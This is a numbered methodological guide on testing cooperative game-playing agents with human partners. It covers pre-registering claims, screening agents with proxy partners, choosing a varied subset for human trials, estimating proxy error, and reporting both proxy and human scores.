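1. State the claim before testing. "This agent scores at least 120 with beginners in their first game" needs a different trial from "this agent scores higher than that one". The claim should specify the people, the kitchens, the amount of practice and the smallest difference that matters, which together determine how many people to recruit. Registering it in advance, as in the Hanabi challenge, makes it harder to change the claim to fit the results.

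2. Screen all 40 versions with several proxies that none of them trained with, such as a clone of held-out players, a planner with human flaws and a set of ZSC-Eval partners. Discard versions that fail with all of them, after watching a few games to find out why. In their method for testing service agents, Wang and colleagues also ask testers to fix and record each proxy's model, prompt and random seed. Averaging several proxies is no substitute for people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found that neither larger language models nor simple combinations of models reliably brought simulated participants closer to real ones.

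3. Test a varied subset with people. Eight agents might include the three with the highest proxy scores, some from the middle and bottom of the remaining range, and any on which the proxies disagree. Testing only the top few would make the proxy look too generous, because selection inflates their scores, and would hardly show whether higher proxy scores mean anything. If 60 people play with all eight agents in random order, and a person's scores with any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, the trial has 80% power to detect a difference of about 14 points in one planned comparison. Comparing all 28 pairs requires a stricter significance threshold.

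4. Estimate the proxy's error for each tested agent, and how much the error varies between agents. Suppose the eight errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. If they are roughly normally distributed, the 95% range for the error of another agent of the same kind extends about 38 points to either side of their mean. Testing 20 agents instead of eight would narrow this only to about 32 points, and recruiting more people for the same eight would do little. An agent built by a new method may fall outside the range altogether.

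5. Report both scores for every agent that people played with, including those for which the proxy was badly wrong. Give the margins of error, the number of people and the rule for choosing the subset. For agents that only the proxies tested, leave the human score blank or give the full range from the error estimate, so that readers don't mistake a corrected prediction for a result with people.
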